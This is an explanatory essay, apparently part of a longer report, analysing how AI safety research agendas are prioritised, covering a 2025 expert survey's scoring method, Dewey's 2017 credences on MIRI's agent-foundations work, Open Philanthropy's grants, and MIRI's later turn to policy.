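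Raising tractability to 5 has a larger effect because it replaces the lower of the two averages. But few supporters of foundational work would claim that $10 million is sure to produce measurable advances in two years. Low tractability is also not the only reason for the low rank, since on importance alone, embedded agency would be 58th and decision theory 51st. The importance statement set no deadline or budget, so these raters seem to have doubted how much a solution would help, as well as how soon it could arrive.

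An average can also hide a split between two opposed camps. The area with the most disagreement in the survey was verifiable AI architectures, systems designed so that people can prove things about their behaviour. Its 12 importance ratings averaged 3.92, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 2.63. Seven ratings of 5, two of 4, one of 2 and two of 1 would produce exactly these figures. A funder would learn more from why people at each end chose their ratings than from an average of "agree". Decision theory and embedded agency are not among the ten areas with the most disagreement, so lukewarm opinions probably explain more of their middling averages.

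O'Brien and colleagues shortlist 15 areas as the most promising and state that each averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of them averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Applying the rule strictly would replace these two with the areas ranked 16th and 19th. This makes no difference to agent foundations, but it would matter to a funder who supported only shortlisted areas.

### Why the scores are not amounts of value

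The top area has a promise score of 21.25 and embedded agency has 10.96, but this doesn't mean that a dollar does about twice as much good in the top area. The scores are based on ordinal answers, which have an order but no fixed distances between them. Respondents didn't state how far "agree" is above "neutral".

Numbering the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would not change anyone's answers or the order of the options, but it would raise the ratio between the two scores from 1.9 to 2.4. It would also move embedded agency above "preventing model self-exfiltration" (stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers), which ranks one place above it in the published table.

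The ratio becomes even less certain if real differences in value grow quickly along the scale. Summed over both questions, the average ratings of the two areas are 2.6 steps apart. If each step on either scale represented a doubling of value, for example, the top area would do about six times as much good per dollar. If each step represented a tenfold increase, it would do about 400 times as much. By the standard that 80,000 Hours uses, a sixfold difference is close to a tie, while a 400-fold difference makes the order fairly secure. The survey provides no way to choose between these figures.

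If each step up the rating scale multiplies value by the same factor, the ratings should be added instead of multiplied. An area rated 5 and 3 would then tie with an area rated 4 and 4, whereas multiplying puts the balanced area ahead by 16 to 15. If the step from 4 to 5 were larger than the others, the area with the 5 would lead. O'Brien and colleagues multiply because they think an area has to score well on both questions to deserve priority. That rule is sensible for drawing up a shortlist, but the resulting scores aren't estimates of benefit.

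Another difficulty is that agreement measures confidence as well as the size of the benefit. A respondent who is sure that an area would bring a modest but significant reduction in risk can strongly agree with the importance statement. Another respondent might see a 10% chance that solving an area would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a 90% chance that it would change nothing. The expected benefit is two percentage points, which could well be more than in the first case, but this respondent may disagree with the statement because they think it is probably false. Much of the case for foundational work rests on a small chance of a large benefit, so an agreement scale is likely to undervalue it.

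### What the definitions favour and leave out

O'Brien and colleagues chose their definitions for practical reasons. Funders and policymakers often make decisions at roughly the scale of $10 million over two years. Numerical thresholds for harm give experts from different backgrounds the same question to answer, much as nuclear regulators use numerical targets for the risk of death. They meant the survey to convey the value of marginal, near-term contributions rather than "grand challenges", and they acknowledge that this puts slower and more expensive research at a disadvantage.

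To compensate, they separately list the areas where importance exceeds tractability by the most. Access controls for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are at the top, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, is also listed, with 4.25 and 3.25. Every area on the list averages at least 4 for importance, so agent foundations doesn't appear. The list therefore helps difficult research only if experts agree that it is important.

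The two-year limit matters most to people who expect AGI to take a long time. In the previous section's illustrative scenarios, almost all the value of foundational work came from long timelines. If timelines are long, a theory that takes ten years to mature could be very valuable, but a respondent who believed this would still have to disagree that two years of funding would bring measurable advances.

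The threshold for severe harm also means that an area that would prevent an accident with 200 deaths can get the same score, 5, as one that would prevent human extinction. That may be acceptable to a government department responsible for industrial safety, but funders mainly concerned with extinction need a scale that rates the second area far higher. Such a scale could reorder the table. It would probably raise the ranking of agent foundations, whose supporters tend to have superintelligent systems in mind, but the published ratings are not enough to work out by how much.

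Respondents did not rate neglectedness, but it could have influenced their tractability ratings because the tractability statement specifies a fixed sum of $10 million. In the framework described in the introduction, progress per extra dollar is tractability multiplied by neglectedness, so a respondent who knew that a field was tiny could have rated it as more tractable because $10 million would achieve more there. It is unclear whether anyone reasoned this way, since the survey form included no spending figures and "measurable advances" are not the same as a share of the problem solved.

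The top-ranked evaluation areas already had substantial support. AI companies, nonprofits such as METR, and government institutes were testing models for dangerous abilities, and Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. O'Brien and colleagues still recommend immediate funding for dangerous-capability evaluations, arguing that they are underfunded relative to the risk. Their direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work named a lack of funding for top talent as its main bottleneck. This suggests that more money would be useful, but not that evaluations are more neglected than theory.

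The scores also depend on an unstated assumption about the route to AGI. O'Brien and colleagues paid particular attention to large language models and based their list of areas mainly on a 2024 review of safety problems in those models. Their category for other systems included robots, machine vision and whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but none of its four areas received enough ratings to be scored. The high scores for evaluating and monitoring language models are therefore best read as conditional on prosaic AGI. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a 60% probability has no survey scores to use for the other 40%.

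Leaving out the assumption behind a rating also makes it harder to know how to update the rating when new evidence arrives. Two experts might both rate agent foundations low, one because they think a theory of idealised agents will not apply to language models, and the other because they expect ordinary testing to be enough. Evidence that AGI will need a new design should lead the first expert to raise the rating, but the second might leave it unchanged.

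The score also does not subtract any harm. One respondent worried that research in the top-ranked area might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, which could offset its safety benefits. Such a concern may have lowered someone's importance rating, but respondents had no separate place to record it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They received fewer responses than they had aimed for, and the ratings were spread unevenly, with no area in fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy receiving enough. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether people had rated their own research. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that were missing from the list, and new problems had appeared by the time of publication, including some connected with "reasoning" models that do more computation before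 they answer. The survey is therefore a limited guide to exact ranks. The broad preference for evaluation and monitoring is more credible, because the five areas with the strongest agreement were all of this kind, and each had at least seven importance ratings and placed in the top 14.

Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks instead of research areas. They judged that each risk would have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For several, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance above 10% even with those measures. Estimates like these could give a funder a better measure of importance than a single threshold of 100 deaths. To rank agendas, the funder would still need to know how much each kind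 of research reduces each risk.

### Conceptual bottlenecks and benchmarks

The preference for measurable progress is older than the 2025 survey. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) rated 12 machine-learning problems from one to three dots on each of three factors. It defined each level roughly as follows.

| Dots | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
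|---|---|---|---|
| One | Progress reduces the risk of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Large efforts would not be very fruitful yet, possibly because of conceptual bottlenecks |
| Two | Progress directly reduces the risk of permanent catastrophes | Gets some attention, or closely related problems get plenty | Researchers can expect reliable, continual progress |
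| Three | Progress directly reduces the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few papers at leading conferences | A large effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains |

Anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system meets something unusual, received three dots for tractability. Value clarification, which means building systems that help people reason about what they should value, received one. Agent foundations is not in the table, but the definitions largely determine what its score would be. The "deconfusion" argument for this work is that researchers lack the right concepts, and a problem of that kind gets one dot for tractability by definition, however good the research on it is.

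Suppose agent foundations received the maximum of three dots for importance and neglectedness, but one for tractability. Multiplying the three factors, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not do, would give it 9 points. Anomaly detection would get 18, with three dots for importance, two for neglectedness and three for tractability. Agent foundations could not match that score unless somebody first removed the bottleneck that limits its tractability, which is the purpose of the research.

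The definition makes sense because hiring more people may achieve very little if nobody knows how to begin on a problem, and a funder should take that into account. But the lowest level, one dot, combines problems where progress is unlikely to matter with problems where progress is rare but would be very valuable. Estimating probabilities could separate the two.

A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave tractability its usual definition, which favors neither experiments nor theory. It added that a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) and researchers are making progress on them. Most empirical agendas can meet this condition, or soon could by creating a benchmark. A theory of rational agency usually can't, because no standard test gives a numerical score to a partly finished theorem.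 The condition therefore puts foundational work at a disadvantage before anyone has rated a particular project.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that benchmarks are useful because they turn a vague aim into a concrete goal and encourage many research groups to work on it. They also argue that deep learning has many plausible ideas, so an untested one has relatively low expected value. One question on their checklist for papers is therefore whether the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions or have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models. A yes counts as a sign of fragility, although no single answer is decisive. The 2016 paper on logical induction would get a yes because its algorithm is too slow to demonstrate on any such task, while an experiment on a current language model would do better.

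The argument is strongest where researchers can test ideas cheaply, as they often can in deep learning. Rising benchmark scores are also among the few signs of progress that a funder can see before a grant ends. A theoretical project may go years without a result, and an outsider will find it hard to tell slow progress from none.

But scores on a safety benchmark can rise even if nobody works on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that image classifiers tend to get better at detecting anomalies, which is one such benchmark, as their general accuracy improves. They advise researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities next to its effect on safety, so that readers can see whether it improves safety by more than would have happened anyway. A funder could apply the same test to tractability and count only the gains beyond those that more capable models bring on their own.

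80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems have an advantage over broad ones, and this affects these scorecards too. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that the 2021 paper focused on specific transparency problems, such as making models honest, because they were more tractable and neglected than "interpretability" as a whole. The 2025 survey had separate entries for evaluations of cyber, weapons-related and deceptive abilities, but its single entry for embedded agency covered self-reference, limited resources and the stability of an agent's reasoning. Splitting embedded agency into smaller problems might have given some of them higher tractability scores, but each would probably have scored lower on importance.

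Hendrycks and colleagues call their table a rough sketch. They note that a well-studied problem can have neglected parts, and that newcomers may contribute more to popular problems that are ready for work than to problems held up by missing concepts. They also warn that the whole research community should not follow the same marginal ranking, because the neglected problems would become overcrowded.

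## Open Philanthropy's 2017 estimate for highly reliable agent design

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety in 2017, assessed MIRI's theoretical agenda in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He gave rough probabilities for the main steps of his argument, which few raters in a survey can do, and ended with a credence of about 10% that the agenda would be very helpful. He thought it very likely that parts of the post would turn out to be wrong, and published it so that people outside a small circle of colleagues could correct him.

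The post grew out of a long review. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess recent results by MIRI, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000.

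### The agenda and the case for it

Highly reliable agent design is the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey lists four topics:

- **Epistemology:** how a system should form beliefs about a world that contains the computer it runs on, and in which other agents may be simulating it.
- **Decision theory:** how an agent should choose when its decisions are logically linked to those of others, such as copies of itself or agents that can predict it, and how it can avoid giving others a reason to threaten it.
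- **Logical uncertainty:** the problem that logical induction addresses, of giving sensible odds on logical facts that are too costly to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can reason reliably about a similar agent that has far more computing power, without simulating it.

A finished theory would combine the answers to describe a whole AI system, leaving efficiency aside. The closest existing example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI is unsatisfying as an account of how an AI should reason.

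He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for the agenda, then fell back on a simple one. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. The right approach is therefore to understand such a system before building it. This argument doesn't require anyone to predict a particular failure. Its appeal comes from basic science, where people such as Maxwell and Turing worked on fundamental confusions and found truths nobody could easily have foreseen.

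Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but corrected the part about mistakes. He meant early design choices that look small but make the resulting system extremely hard to align. His example was the early 1970s decision to end text strings in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing their length, which still causes security holes. He did not think AGI code had to be bug-free or proven safe. If a careful team's design was seriously flawed, he expected that the system would most likely not work, or that the team would see it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

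Soares's version is easier to defend because he predicts that developers will get stuck, rather than that every small error will end in disaster. Developers who get stuck could also discover that they need theory. Whether they would discover this early enough depends on how long the theory takes to develop and how long competitors are willing to wait.

### Dewey's four credences

| Credence | Claim |
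|---|---|
| About 25% | The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | If the theory matured and researchers did relatively little other alignment work, it would significantly help them build aligned systems in time |
| About 75% | Other research, chiefly "learning to reason from humans", is more promising |
| About 10% | The theory will be very helpful, allowing for other alignment research |

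The 25% reflects a poor track record. Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix its problems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but this is a much weaker claim than MIRI's. He also thought that practical approximations to the theory might require too much computation, or might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs could in principle count as an approximation of ideal induction, but describing it this way might not help anyone understand how it fails. Much of the credence he still had came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017.

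The agenda's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers helped bring the figure down to 20%. Dewey thought poor communication was unlikely to explain their lack of interest, because reviewers' summaries of MIRI's papers had generally been thoughtful and accurate, and academics had shown much more interest in other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility (designing systems that accept correction). He still took seriously the idea that researchers had overlooked the agenda, since MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, and few professional philosophers had taken up its decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance.

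"Learning to reason from humans" means training a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Dewey drew heavily on Paul Christiano, who argued that the imitation need not be perfect, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Ideally, the system would also recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting. If this approach worked, Dewey thought MIRI's theory would add little. He thought a serious lack of theory would probably cause some informative failures in earlier systems, though he granted that certain failures might appear only in very powerful ones.

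He had three reasons for not going above 75%. In systems far more powerful than people, learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align than formal ones, parts of MIRI's theory might prove necessary for reliability, and his own arguments were loose. He also gave weight to the judgement of MIRI's researchers, who had thought about AI risk for years. He thought it would be a mistake to put only a 1% chance on their views being closer to the truth than his.

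### Why 10% and not 5%

If theory has a 20% chance of helping on its own, and a 25% chance that nothing better makes it redundant, multiplying the two gives 5%, half of Dewey's figure. He did not claim to have multiplied them, and doing so would be correct only if the two events were independent.

The table below treats "more promising" as meaning "enough without the theory", which is a stronger claim than Dewey made. Both columns use his figures of 20% and 75%, and the rest of the arithmetic is illustrative.

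| Case | If independent | To reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Theory would help and other research falls short | 5% | 10% |
| Theory would help, but other research is enough | 15% | 10% |
| Theory would not help, and other research is enough | 60% | 65% |
| Theory would not help and other research falls short | 20% | 15% |

The two credences alone are compatible with any overlap from 0% to 20%. For the overlap to be 10%, other research must fall short in half of the cases where theory would help, but in only about a fifth of the cases where it would not. Dewey's reasons make some link of this kind plausible. For example, if learning from humans turns out to need a theory of logical uncertainty, that would make MIRI's work useful and also make other research insufficient.

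A second explanation is that the theory might help even where other research is enough. If it had a one-in-three chance of helping in those cases, the total would be 20% × (25% + 75% × 1/3), or 10%. Deference to MIRI could also explain the gap. Someone who estimated 5% on their own would reach about 10% if they put 9% weight on the view that the theory had a 60% chance of being very helpful. Dewey also called his figures approximate, so part of the gap may be rounding.

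### How much support 10% justifies

The 10% chance of significant help is conditional on the theory reaching a high level of maturity, so it roughly measures importance and leaves out tractability. If a grant raised the chance of a mature theory by one percentage point, it would raise the chance of significant help by 0.1 percentage points. The 2016 review found limited progress, which was a reason to expect a grant to have a small effect.

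Dewey also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who know both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's agenda seemed much less useful for that. On the other hand, he thought that other funders were likely to neglect the agenda, and that MIRI could expand if it had more money, while other technical safety work usually also required a lot of staff time.

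He concluded that someone should fund enough of this work to keep gathering evidence about whether it applies to advanced AI, to expose other researchers to it, and to make it reasonably likely that people would find out if it mattered more than it seemed to. This is an argument from the value of information. He thought MIRI's existing size was about right for this purpose and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

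A commenter named Eli suspected that Dewey would have called MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as large. This is a fair criticism, because the post gives no basis for a particular number of researchers. Eli would also want as many people as were available to work on a topic with a 10% chance of being instrumental to humanity's survival, but that doesn't account for what those people could do instead. With Dewey's 10% and 75% as f and e in the two-agenda model, f/e is about 0.13. If both kinds of work were equally tractable, the next researcher should choose theory only if the other field already had more than 7.5 times as many people.

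Open Philanthropy's view of timelines also weakened its case for funding theory. In a talk the same year, Dewey (2017) put the chance of transformative AI, with an impact at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, at more than 10% by 2036. Open Philanthropy believed it could make the biggest difference if AI arrived that soon, so a major test for its grants was whether the work would be useful if AGI came within about 20 years. The advisers in the 2016 review had strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within that time. A funder focused on later arrival could accept all of Dewey's reasoning about current systems and still give more money to theory.

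### Objections in the comments

Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano accepted the basic point but replied that his approach was more concrete, since he was already writing code for it, and therefore easier to criticise. He also expected MIRI's approach to run into many of the same problems. A logical inductor, for instance, could be unreliable in much the same way as a trained neural network. If so, he thought, researchers should work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or self-reference.

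MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could not see any consistent way to fill in the details so that the whole scheme worked. Wei Dai had found this sort of scrutiny missing when Dewey gave 75% to a family of approaches that included Christiano's.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI attributed the disagreement to differing views of how hard the alternatives are. He quoted an earlier comment in which Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of working and described MIRI's position as "obviously not". Dewey's 75% is consistent with Christiano's estimate because it covered a wider set of approaches. The difference between the two figures shows how much an estimate depends on the breadth of the category, which also affected the survey scores.

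Wei Dai also asked how an AI restricted to reasoning that people approve of could compete with one without that restriction. He thought MIRI's theory might let developers abandon opaque designs altogether. Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to achieve this. Christiano preferred his systems to be competitive but did not think this was essential, and he wanted to compare how hard it would be for each approach to reach the same goal.

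Tobias, another commenter, thought that a sudden jump in AI's power would favour principled designs, because developers might get only one attempt. With gradual progress, they could test systems, see warning signs and try several methods. Dewey was not ready to accept that MIRI's approach was more principled. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would expose people to more risk, and he preferred systems that people could correct. A belief in sudden progress therefore favours theory only if one trusts the formal solution more than the ability to make corrections.

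Kaj, also in the comments, questioned the standard behind the 25% by comparing MIRI's theory to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must eventually happen. Programmers use temporal logic to specify how several processes should share data. It describes only part of a program but makes that part much easier to get right. If MIRI's theory could do the same for part of an AI system, it could be useful without being complete. Dewey found the comparison interesting.

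Wei Dai also pointed out that all four advisers either had backgrounds in machine learning or favoured alignment approaches that used it, so they might share a blind spot. One reply was that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone else outside the organisation. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2016 review that he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. This makes it less likely that hostility to theory explains the low estimate, though it doesn't rule out a shared bias.

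### What would move the estimate

Dewey named three kinds of evidence that bear directly on his credences. Significant problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about the theory but more pessimistic about technical alignment work as a whole. Success in applying formal descriptions to real AI systems was most likely to raise his credence that the theory would be applicable. He suggested studying AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in effect reasons under logical uncertainty because it cannot compute the full game tree. He would also think better of the theory if advanced AI turned out unlike the systems of 2017, but he didn't know how to get much evidence about the theory's applicability in that case.

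The results below come from applying hypothetical changes to his credences, and he published none of them. Each column is based on a different explanation for the missing five percentage points. Either the theory tends to help where other research falls short, or it sometimes helps even where other research is enough.

| Illustrative change | Result if the events are linked | Result if theory can add to success |
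|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% |
| Credence in other research falls from 75% to 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Other research certainly falls short | 40% | 20% |
| Credence that theory applies rises from 25% to 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Advanced AI is certainly unlike that of 2017 | 24% | 24% |
| Advanced AI certainly resembles that of 2017 | 4% | 4% |

If the events are linked, theory would help in 40% of the cases where other research falls short (10 of 25 percentage points). Raising the chance that other research falls short from 25% to 50% therefore doubles the result from 10% to 20%. It also doubles the chance that neither approach works, from 15% to 30%. This matches Dewey's remark that such news would make him more optimistic about MIRI's theory and more pessimistic overall. In the second column, the chance that mature theory would help stays fixed at 20%, so bad news about other research can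 only make that help more likely to be needed.

Dewey reduced 25% to 20% because of the lack of advocates, then halved that to 10%. If the theory's applicability doubles to 50%, the same proportional reductions give 20%. This is probably too high, because a theory that explained current systems would gain credence mainly in worlds where AI resembles those systems, and learning from humans has a good chance of working in those worlds too. If other research fell short in only a quarter of the added cases, rather than half, the result would be 15%.

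The last two rows need an assumption that Dewey did not supply. They assume a 30% chance that AGI will be unlike the AI of 2017, with the theory 60% likely to apply if so and 10% likely if not. These figures average to his 25%. They also imply that someone who became 90% confident that AGI will resemble the AI of 2017 would lower the final credence from 10% to 6%. Evidence that today's methods lead to AGI lowers support for the theory, while evidence that those methods are hard to align raises it, so someone who has seen both cannot tell from Dewey's post alone whether the theory now deserves more or less support.

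### The October 2017 grant

About three months after the post, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant. Nick Beckstead, not Dewey, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons for it. First, an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

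The enthusiastic reviewer addressed one of Dewey's doubts, which was that the theory lacked advocates. Even if Dewey had dropped this doubt entirely, the 20% would have returned only to 25%, and the final 10% would have risen to 12.5%. One reviewer could hardly justify that much, and the doubt had nothing to do with whether the theory would work. Changes in Dewey's inputs therefore do not explain why the grant was two and a half times as large.

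According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend a year from 2018 to 2020, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding so that grantees wouldn't rely on it too heavily. The estimate implied an annual budget of $2.5 million, compared with about $2 million in 2016. This was moderate growth, but more than Dewey had been ready to recommend.

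Open Philanthropy followed his estimate in one respect, treating a small chance of great value as enough to justify support. It based the amount on MIRI's plans and its own rules. The grant covered all of MIRI's work, including a machine-learning agenda announced in 2016, so it was not a response to the 10% estimate alone.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, this time with a committee as the investigator. It awarded another $7.7 million over two years in 2020, which together with the rest of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021. Annual support was then almost nine times the 2016 figure. This does not imply a similar rise in anyone's credence, partly because some of the money came from a new donor, Ben Delo. MIRI later turned from this research to policy.

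### Learning from human data since 2017

In his 2017 talk, Dewey singled out joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's behaviour and the ratings guide its training. Developers later used this method on language models that had already learned from large amounts of human writing. Dewey's expectation that learning from human data would apply to advanced AI has therefore held up well so far.

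How well it aligns such systems is less clear. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its claims as intuitions, says that models become better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *How hard a problem is alignment*, the author is more hopeful than five years earlier, largely because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work is done.

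Dewey also hoped for something more specific than the success of human feedback. He wanted systems whose individual reasoning steps people would endorse. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not ensure that people would approve of the steps. The good results of current training therefore only partly support his 75%.

Dewey's estimate left out the possibility that the alternative would do harm. *What just happened?*, an essay on the recent history of the field, argues that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies advance AI capabilities. If so, MIRI's theory was a better investment relative to the alternative than the 10% and 75% suggest, even if it was no more likely to help than Dewey thought.

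## MIRI's move from foundational research to policy

Dewey doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to real AI systems. MIRI's leaders were far more convinced that alignment needed theory, and in 2018 they chose research over outreach. By mid-2024, within seven years of Dewey's post, they too ranked other work above theory. Their top priorities were policy and public communication, and MIRI's agent-foundations team had left. MIRI considered alignment very hard throughout, so that belief is compatible with putting either research or policy first.

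### From new foundations to a call for a halt

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that its researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that developers could understand and align from the start, and that could replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections. They wrote software to test their ideas, so MIRI could hire engineers, whereas before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept most results secret by default, partly because it feared that some might help others build more capable AI.

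Soares's reasons fit the two-agenda model closely. He thought theory was necessary because an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, even after major progress on making current systems robust. He thought it was tractable because MIRI had cleared up confusions before and the new work could absorb more people, and he called it "very possible" that enough confusion would be gone before AGI arrived. He also argued that it was neglected, since he believed outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the activity motivated by AGI safety, while few people worked directly on the core problems.

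Two years later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work was also moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. Some researchers left MIRI, and others tried to rescue the project. MIRI spent more in 2020 than in any other year from 2019 to 2024, so money was not the obstacle.

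The 2017 programme had failed, but MIRI's work on agent foundations continued. MIRI's favourites among its public work from 2020 were two new theories of agency. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

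MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, with what it later called scaled-back ambitions for alignment research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI (2023) then announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its 2024 strategy put policy first, with the aim of securing an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

At the end of June 2024 the agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. According to MIRI, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against it.

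MIRI still did a small amount of alignment research in-house. MIRI (2025) forecast that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, but "research" now largely meant governance work. Early in 2026, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts and the proceeds of a fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026), so a shortage of money does not explain why it now funds so little theory. MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are still about policy and communications.

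### Time is a separate input

The two-agenda model uses a single figure, tF, for the tractability of theory, which combines how fast research advances with whether it will finish before AGI arrives. Since MIRI's leaders changed their minds about both, it helps to write tF as r × s, where r is the progress that doubling the number of researchers would produce with unlimited time, and s is the chance that the results arrive before AGI. Neither depends on whether theory is necessary, so theory could be necessary even if nobody can finish it in time.

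In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. MIRI added that AGI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. The table compares a median arrival time of 30 years with a median of nine years. The project lengths are invented, and the figures assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year.

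| Years the research takes | s if the median arrival is 30 years away | s if it is 9 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Shorter timelines reduce a five-year project's chance of finishing in time by about a quarter, but reduce a 30-year project's chance by four-fifths. They can therefore reverse the ranking of two agendas even if the importance and speed of each stay the same.

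Hiring more people may not make up for lost time. Soares argued in 2018 that the work of naming the alignment problem precisely probably had to be done in sequence, because researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If a theory needs five such steps of three years each, a larger team might make each step more likely to succeed without shortening the sequence much.

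### Which change reversed the order

MIRI's belief in the need for theory hardly changed. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI still described most of the alignment field as working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or as assuming those difficulties away. In the model's terms, f/e stayed high and theory still ranked above experiments, but a third option now ranked above both.

MIRI's estimate of tractability fell after the 2017 programme. Its researchers had also found their progress hard to predict. For 2016, they had expected significant progress on value learning and error tolerance and little on Vingean reflection, but MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) admits that the opposite happened. They also came to think they had less time, especially after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned out more impressive than some of them had expected.

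Meanwhile, policy work looked more promising. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and senators invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum that opened with a question about the probability of doom. MIRI had not expected officials to be so receptive. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

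A calculation with invented numbers shows how these changes could combine. Ignoring the size of each field, theory's value is f × r × s, with f fixed at 0.9. At the start, r is 1 and s is 0.71, its value for a 15-year project when the median arrival of AGI is 30 years away.

| Illustrative case | Value of theory | Value of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Progress is half as fast | 0.32 | 0.10 |
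| Median arrival is 9 years away | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Both of these changes | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Policy alone becomes three times as promising | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| All three changes | 0.14 | 0.30 |

No single change is enough to put policy first here, and neither is the combination of slower progress and less time. These numbers fit MIRI's history but do not prove anything about it. In 2020 its leaders already thought their research was slow and time was short, yet they spent the next two years looking for better technical plans. Until the events of 2023, MIRI had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement. The disappointing results were enough to end one research programme, but MIRI put policy first only once it looked like a better alternative.

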